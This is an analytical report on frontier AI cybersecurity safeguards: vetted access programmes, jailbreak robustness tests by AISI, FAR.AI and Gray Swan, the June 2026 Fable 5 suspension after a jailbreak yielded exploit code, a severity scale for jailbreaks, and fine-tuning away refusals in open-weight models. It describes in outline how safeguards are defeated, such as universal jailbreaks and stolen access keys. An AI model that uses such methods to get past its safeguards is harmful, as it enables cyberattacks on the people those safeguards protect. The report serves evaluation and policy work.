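Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Both kinds of applicant describe their security work. Red Team applicants also need evidence of competence, such as testing certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team. It makes these decisions itself, but reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

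OpenAI likewise decides who gets into Daybreak. Its criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. The same level of access permits less as models improve. A user with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol but needs Red access for the same reduction with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Permission makes a large difference to what a model will do. In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Refusals probably account for most of the gap, though the Cyber model may also be more skilled because it is specialised.

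The most restricted model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a few approved customers got it at first, because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful. OpenAI had reason to be careful, since the model wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

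Neither company lifts every restriction. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference at every level. OpenAI forbids work on systems the user neither owns nor has permission to test. That rule is hard to apply because a request to break into a server reads the same whether or not the owner has agreed. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set, but a dishonest researcher can describe a false scope. Anthropic therefore keeps records of what most approved users do.

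Approved companies can't automatically pass their access on. A security firm needs further approval before it uses Claude for clients. Usually, the firm's own staff run the model and the client receives only the finished work. This would make it harder to set up a platform like the one through which the chikungunya researchers reached Claude.

### The defenders' head start

Giving defenders access first helps only if they fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. The share of serious flaws for which users have installed a fix by then is therefore a better measure of success than the number of flaws found. Comparing later break-ins through software the defenders had checked with those through similar unchecked software would be better still.

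By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic said that verifying, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress. Its public dashboard that day, quoted by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called this "weird" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details and was asking people to trust it.

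More details came out over the summer, but the figures were inconsistent. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's published figures nearly five months into the project. The company counted 26,153 findings, but its ledger of individual flaws had only 2,736 entries. The ledger marked 202 of these as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher count of 421 fixes, which is still only 1.6 percent of the findings.

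Many of the flaws may also be less serious than they sounded. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the two most severe classes, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. The maintainers' lower ratings make the project's achievement look smaller, but they also make the unrepaired flaws look less dangerous.

Based on the dashboard, maintainers fixed roughly 100 flaws a month between late May and Garrity's check. At that rate, fixing the remaining 2,096 would take nearly two years, not counting findings Anthropic had not yet reported. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Unreported findings are also a risk, since anyone who stole them would have a list of places to attack.

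Companies that control their own software have done better. Claw Times, citing Engadget, reports that Mozilla found and patched 271 flaws with Mythos for one Firefox release. The Hacker News (2026) wrote in May that software vendors were shipping more fixes than ever, and that Microsoft expected its monthly batches to keep growing. Much of this work presumably doesn't appear in a ledger of open-source flaws.

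In November GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Bot Mutiny. Some may be in code written since the spring, but a stronger model probably also finds flaws that an earlier one missed. If so, defenders need a new head start with each generation of models.

Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers already had equivalent tools and Anthropic had no head start to give defenders. But the security company XBOW, quoted by The Hacker News, calls Mythos "substantially better than prior models at finding vulnerability candidates". The larger difference may be in exploiting flaws, at which Mythos Preview far outdid Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox tests. A head start on that skill is useful to defenders even if other models find as many flaws.

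### Impostors and insiders

An attacker who wants the full capability can apply under a false name or, like the French-speaking activist, use stolen access keys. For Defense Access, Anthropic now requires keys to expire within seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting keys. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. These measures make a stolen key much less useful, but for some other safeguards, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement that they are in place.

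Limiting a model to a few users is not enough to keep outsiders out. Unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations. Each partner's staff, contractors and computer systems give outsiders more ways to gain access, and the developer controls none of them.

Insiders can misuse access they were legitimately given. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check of qualifications or employment. Limiting the number of users reduces this risk a little. If an organisation exceeds its limit, Anthropic suspends access for all of its workspaces until the organisation is back within the limit. The risk can also come from the institution itself. Wybitul suggests asking institutions to confirm a researcher's affiliation, but confirmation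 from the military institute behind the chikungunya project would not have shown Anthropic what the project was for.

### Who gets left out

Stricter vetting excludes more honest people. O’Shei (2026) accepts in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricted access is a practical response, but argues that it favours companies that can afford the compliance work. The open-source projects those companies depend on have no such budgets, and their maintainers receive large numbers of automated reports.

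Anthropic has partly met this objection by letting maintainers apply for Defense Access as individuals, but individuals can't apply for the Red tier at either company. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work for a client.

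Foreign organisations have had a harder time getting access. Glasswing had expanded to more than fifteen countries, but when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it could offer the model only to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. According to Claw Times, OpenAI gave European Union institutions preview access to an earlier security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, when Anthropic had not done the same with Mythos.

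OpenAI agrees that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" and concedes that too many defenders still lack access. It has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. It also works through firms such as Accenture and IBM. A small hospital may be better off with help from such a firm than with the model itself, because it probably has nobody who could use the model or install hundreds of fixes.

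However, wider access is likely to let in more attackers. If there is one attacker for every 50,000 honest credential holders, as in the invented figures above, a programme with 1,000 users has about a 2 percent chance of including an attacker, while one with 500,000 users would include about ten.

At present, the companies that sell the models mostly decide who may use the full capability. Through these decisions they can give one firm an advantage over its competitors, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares verification to the rules that make banks identify their customers. The checks are similar, but the law sets the rules for banks, while Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own. If Anthropic rejects an applicant, the remedy is to apply again after seven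 days.

Governments could take over some decisions about who gets access, though the US government's involvement so far has hardly helped foreign applicants. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a more limited role, in which developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator within the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to agencies and companies able to prepare defences. Defenders whom no developer had selected could then get a warning, even if they couldn't use the model. The proposal covers only US companies and agencies, so a hospital in Kenya running the same software would still depend on someone else to pass the warning on.

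## Robustness: how well safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them

An attacker who can't get trusted access can still try to defeat the safeguards on a model's public version. Robustness is how much skill, time and money a capable attacker would need to defeat them. Testing laboratories rate a safe by how many minutes someone with proper tools needs to break into it, and researchers have begun to rate AI safeguards in much the same way.

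How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak also matters. Anthropic distinguishes minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it.

A universal jailbreak saves an attacker much more time than a narrow one because a serious attack has many steps. Suppose a project involves ten different requests that the safeguards should block, and that finding a way past a block takes five hours. An attacker who needs a separate narrow jailbreak for each request will spend 50 hours finding them, which gives the developer more time to notice and close the account. A universal jailbreak works on all ten requests, so the attacker needs only five hours.

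### How long experts take

The most direct way to measure robustness is to have experts pose as attackers and time them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older system, using a weakness that was already public. On the newer one, an expert had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

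Both systems still failed, as had every other system whose safeguards AISI had tested. The jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Safeguards improved unevenly across subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put more work into biology, and AISI suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may also be easier to defend without turning away honest users.

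More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

Seven hours of expert work would deter someone acting on impulse, but hardly a state agency. And only one expert has to do it. If that expert shares a universal jailbreak with 100 people, the work averages about four minutes per person. How quickly the developer finds and fixes the weakness therefore matters as much as how long an attacker needs to find it.

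By 2026, cybersecurity safeguards on at least one model were about as hard to defeat as the best biology safeguards of the year before. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

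Fable 5's safeguards did much better than any in AISI's 2025 report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before the model's launch in June 2026, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. That total is not directly comparable with one expert's seven hours, since much of the testers' work may have overlapped.

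### What it means to find nothing

When testers succeed, they learn roughly how much effort an attack takes. When they fail, they learn only that it probably takes more than they put in. Statistics can make this more exact. Suppose that testers make 1,000 independent attempts, each with the same probability $p$ of success. The chance that every attempt fails is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

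$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If 1,000 attempts to defeat a safeguard all fail, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.3 percent. At any higher rate, 1,000 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

An attacker with a success rate of 0.3 percent would need only about 330 attempts on average to succeed. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ attempts all fail, the success rate is below about $3/n$, so testers would need about three million failures in a row to lower that limit to one in a million.

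The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. A thousand failures by testers using a list of old methods are almost no evidence of how the safeguard would hold up against an expert with a new one. If the attempts are all small variations on one idea, they aren't independent, and together they may provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

### Four models under the same attack

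Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that this doesn't show how one company's safeguards compare with another's. To make that comparison, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks in July 2026 on leading models from four companies.

FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Software put together 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known types, and an experienced tester designed another 500. FAR.AI first tried each jailbreak on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it got detailed, relevant and harmful answers to at least 75 percent of the requests in a field.

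| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5. The expert had not tailored them to Grok or any other model, so someone who did could presumably find more. The costs are based on random search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing the models than for predicting what a criminal would have to spend.

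By the calculation above, the zeros suggest that fewer than 0.3 percent of random jailbreaks of this type would be universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's software could have generated more than 100 million different jailbreaks, and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000. The result shows that universal jailbreaks are rare in this collection, not that there are none. FAR.AI says that it is "not a certificate of safety."

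FAR.AI also chose all of its jailbreaks in advance, whereas a determined attacker learns from each failure. It left such adaptive attacks for later because they take more resources, but it notes that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI had earlier found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have removed the weakness in the meantime, which would reconcile the two results. Or FAR.AI's preset attacks may have missed something that a skilled person can find in a day, in which case the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence of robustness.

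The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. FAR.AI used automated graders, which missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks in a sample of 600 verdicts that its staff checked by hand. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of requests would appear to work on only about 68 percent and would not count as universal. FAR.AI found similar error rates across the models it could compare, so the ranking should be unaffected.

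FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct or would provide uplift. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models' answers worse, but the *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

A newer model can also be less robust than the one it replaces, even if it improves in one field. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biological weapons against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In every other field, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

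### The weakest model that can do the job

An attacker who fails with one model can try another. If $c_i$ is the cost of defeating the safeguards of model $i$, and $K$ is the set of available models capable enough for the attacker's task, then the cost that matters is

$$C = \min_{i \in K} c_i$$

For a task that all four models could do, $C$ was $58 in July. If Anthropic had made Fable 5 ten times as robust, $C$ would still have been $58. Only Grok's developer could have raised it, and to no more than $278 unless Google also improved Gemini.

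FAR.AI's announcement has the subtitle "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". This is true of tasks that the weakest model can do, but the harder the task, the fewer models belong in $K$. If only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can write a particular exploit, their safeguards determine how hard it is for an attacker to get it. Strong safeguards on the most capable models are therefore useful even when other companies' safeguards are poor.

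Safeguards become less valuable as weaker competitors catch up. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time from when defenders learn of a dangerous capability until attackers can readily use it. Safeguards can lengthen this period, which defenders have to use as they use the head start from early access.

All the models in FAR.AI's July comparison run on their developers' servers. In May, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public. The resulting *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the model's built-in safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every field tested. So $C$ is close to zero for anything DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do.

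FAR.AI argues that developers could use existing defences to close the gap in robustness between the models they host, since the attacks that worked on Grok and Gemini are all of known types. That is plausible, because two competitors withstood the same attacks. But copying Fable 5's defences might also bring its many false positives.

### The newest models

AISI's measurements may have gaps from now on. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. AISI did later test at least two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat the hardest hacking exercise it had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). The exercise tested capability, so the result shows that safeguards have more to protect, but not whether they are any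 stronger.

The most recent figures on safeguards come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks from public competitions.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
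| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with a biological weapon would have an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. This is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that an earlier OpenAI model had no universal jailbreaks, because FAR.AI required a jailbreak to work on three quarters of a whole field. Gray Swan's kind of figure is more useful for judging the risk from someone who needs a single answer and doesn't mind being banned, while FAR.AI's is more useful for judging the risk from someone planning a long project.

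Gray Swan also ran a contest from November 16 to 27 in which members of the public attacked 24 models. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 percent of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 percent. These rates differed 38-fold, so developers still varied greatly four months after FAR.AI's comparison.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers. The Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, avoids this by giving models both harmful and harmless requests of the same type. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. Four of the index's five tests were already public,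 and the fifth is a new test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak methods.

Artificial Analysis tests each company's own models through that company's service, with all its safeguards in place. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without any classifiers, as a malicious user could. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which makes scoring easier but leaves out most of the dual-use requests that developers find hardest to judge. It measures how often common methods work rather than how much effort a skilled attacker would need. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than an expert trying for seven hours and failing to defeat the safeguards.

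### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over a single jailbreak took two of the most capable AI models out of use for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5 for vetted users. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report.

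At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

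Anthropic complied but objected the same day. It said the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were simple, minor and already known. It also said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Later tests supported this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

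The officials' view is harder to reconstruct because, according to Anthropic, the order cited national security without giving details and the government presented its evidence only verbally. Officials evidently didn't accept that the finding was routine, since they kept the controls in place for 18 days and lifted them only after Anthropic changed its safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for their caution, whether or not it was the one they had in mind. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from the full abilities of Mythos 5, and someone found a gap in them within three days of the release. Weaker models could reproduce the results, so those results gave attackers nothing new. But that doesn't show what the same method might have achieved against harder targets, and nobody could have been sure of that on the first day.

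Anthropic's first account, its June 12 statement, also left out the exploit code and mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities. Anthropic mentioned the code in its June 30 post. Fable's classifiers are supposed to block exploit writing, among other things.

Even so, an export control was a poor way to deal with a jailbreak because, like the chip rules, the order did not apply to American criminals. Only Anthropic's decision to shut off the models for everyone kept them from using the method. The shutdown also cut off the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5, which shortened their head start.

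Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, with more false positives in ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The order is harder to justify if the government's own specialists thought this of the old safeguards, but this claim also comes from Anthropic.

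### Could any system be free of jailbreaks?

Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the evidence supports it. AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it tested up to 2025, and even the most robust model in Gray Swan's November contest failed about once in 330 attempts.

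A developer could not prove that its system was perfect, even if it had built one, because failed attacks can only put an upper limit on the success rate. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If they made ten million attempts to misuse it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of success, about ten would succeed. Testers would have needed three million attempts without a success to show beforehand that the rate was no higher than one in a million.

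If no safeguard is perfect and a failure could be catastrophic, a developer may be right to withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. The argument against a standard of no jailbreaks therefore does not justify every release. It holds for Fable 5 only because this jailbreak unlocked so little.

A workable standard would therefore depend on what a failure makes possible. It might require that finding a universal jailbreak take a certain amount of expert effort, with more required for more dangerous capabilities, and that the developer fix any weakness within a set time. FAR.AI has proposed a more modest Minimal Standard, under which a model must withstand readily available attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in July, so companies can evidently meet this standard. A model that fails is vulnerable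 to attacks its developer could have prevented, though FAR.AI warns that passing doesn't make a model secure.

### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute was partly about how serious the finding was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score each jailbreak on four criteria.

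| Criterion | What graders ask | Scores zero or low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | other available tools or models can do the same | it significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets and tasks does it work? | it works on a single vulnerability | it works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the method into a real attack? | it takes skilled prompting and many retries | it works on the first or second try |
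| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the method? | it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | it is already public |

Graders score a jailbreak on capability gain and breadth, which describe what the attacker gets, and on ease and discoverability, which describe how soon others could use it. The scores add up to a level. Graders may raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, however easy or well known it is.

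The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

The Fable 5 finding can be graded in the same way, at least roughly:

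- Capability gain is zero on Anthropic's evidence, since much weaker models produced the same results.
- Breadth is low but perhaps not zero, because the method revealed several vulnerabilities rather than one.
- Ease of weaponisation has two sides. The method itself seems to have taken little effort, but nobody has shown that its results could support a real attack.
- Discoverability was probably fairly high. The report had reached the government within three days of the release, so others might soon have found the method too, unless Amazon's researchers had a head start.

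The first score, for capability gain, is zero, so a special rule puts the finding at level 0. Without that rule, the other three scores might have put it at level 1 or 2. The grade therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gain really was zero, and Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about that. A grader who worried about what else the method might make possible would have had to test it on harder targets before giving a score.

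The moving baseline also means that if a competitor's weakly safeguarded model will do something dangerous, a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 do the same thing provides no capability gain and scores zero. That score correctly measures what the one jailbreak adds. But if every company grades itself against the others, each can truthfully report that its own jailbreaks add little, even while the industry as a whole makes the capability easy to get.

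In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match criteria in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the Forum's system to CVSS, the standard security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Fable 5 finding would presumably score low on capability gain under the Forum's system too.

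A shared scale is useful only if people trust the scores, and developers have a reason to give jailbreaks of their own models low scores. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, complains that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are. The companies also decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. In the Fable 5 case, the developer, the company that found the jailbreak and the government eventually examined the evidence together. Doing so before the shutdown would have been better, but a joint review is probably still a more reliable way to grade a jailbreak than relying on any one of them.

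## Open weights: when the developer can no longer intervene

The safeguards around a model work only while the developer runs it. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on computers the developer can't monitor.

| Safeguard on a hosted model | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | gone, unless the user chooses to run them |
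| Monitoring and stored records | gone |
| Vetting and account bans | gone, since there are no accounts |
| Repairing a weakness or withdrawing the model | possible only for future downloads |
| Refusal training | still in the weights, but removable |
| Knowledge the model never learned | still missing, until someone supplies it or trains the model on it |

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, control access to it or withdraw it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The developer can forbid misuse in the licence, but it can hardly enforce the terms against people it can't identify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

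People with modest means can fine-tune away a model's refusals with little loss of ability, and some have already posted such versions of many open-weight models. Testing how often the published version refuses therefore gives only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes this point about its own results. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop an exploit when the request gave no sign of bad intent.

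Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the longest-lasting safeguard, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models, but the filtering has to be thorough. When OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, it also roughly halved several of its collections of biology text. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving, probably because the remaining text still contained most of the same facts.

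### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model before release to be as capable as possible of causing harm, to estimate what other people could do with it. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have built such a model from scratch.

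OpenAI tested the altered gpt-oss on biology and cybersecurity and compared it with its closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of its improvement in biology came from no longer refusing requests and from using a web browser.

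In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little. The altered model did no better than o3 on any test, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. The altered model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. It concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability available in open models but would not significantly advance it, and this contributed to its decision to publish.

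Giving gpt-oss harmful training was a much better test than counting refusals. Active Site's laboratory trial, in which o3 and other models gave novices no significant advantage, offers some independent support for the findings. But Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond what those models could already do.

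Other choices in the study may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The researchers compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a proxy for what attackers could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks. If o3's safeguards worked reasonably well, the public never had access to its full ability, and an open model that matched it would give attackers more new capability than the comparison suggests. A worst-case study is also limited to the training methods available at the time, while anyone with the weights can apply better methods later.

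### When every developer uses the same test

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that it was little more dangerous than models people could already download. This is the marginal-risk argument that Kapoor and colleagues made, and it is hard to fault when applied to a single release.

The trouble comes when each developer in turn applies the test to a slightly stronger model. Some of OpenAI's measurements had error margins of several percentage points, so "no worse" means in practice "not noticeably worse". Suppose developers ignore any gain of up to four points on some test of dangerous capability. If the best public model scores $C_0$, then after $n$ releases the best one can score

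$$C_n = C_0 + 4n$$

Ten releases can together add 40 points, even if no developer releases a model noticeably more dangerous than those already available. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves, and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

A version of the rule with no tolerance at all would stop the drift if everyone obeyed it. But one developer who ignored it would raise the level of danger for all the others, who could then publish equally dangerous models and still comply. Nobody can recall the weights, so the level can't fall again, and the least cautious capable developer ends up setting the standard.

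A fixed ceiling would avoid the drift, because developers would judge each model against the same level of danger no matter how many other models were public. But the ceiling is most useful before anyone has published a model above it. After that, a developer that respects it gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents little harm.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026) does this for general ability. Epoch AI has made similar estimates, including Barry's estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British and American institutes have also tested models' hacking ability, most recently in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably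 to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026).

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | the best since January | general | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 |
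| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | cyber | about 5 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind when Raschka checked. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The shortest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data and inflate scores. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but when CAISI ran a private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent.

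For hacking, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6 to 10 months in 2025, and its December results suggest that it has since held roughly steady. Individual models vary a good deal. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a cyber assessment in July, against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models. About three months later, Moonshot announced K3's successor, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated company networks.

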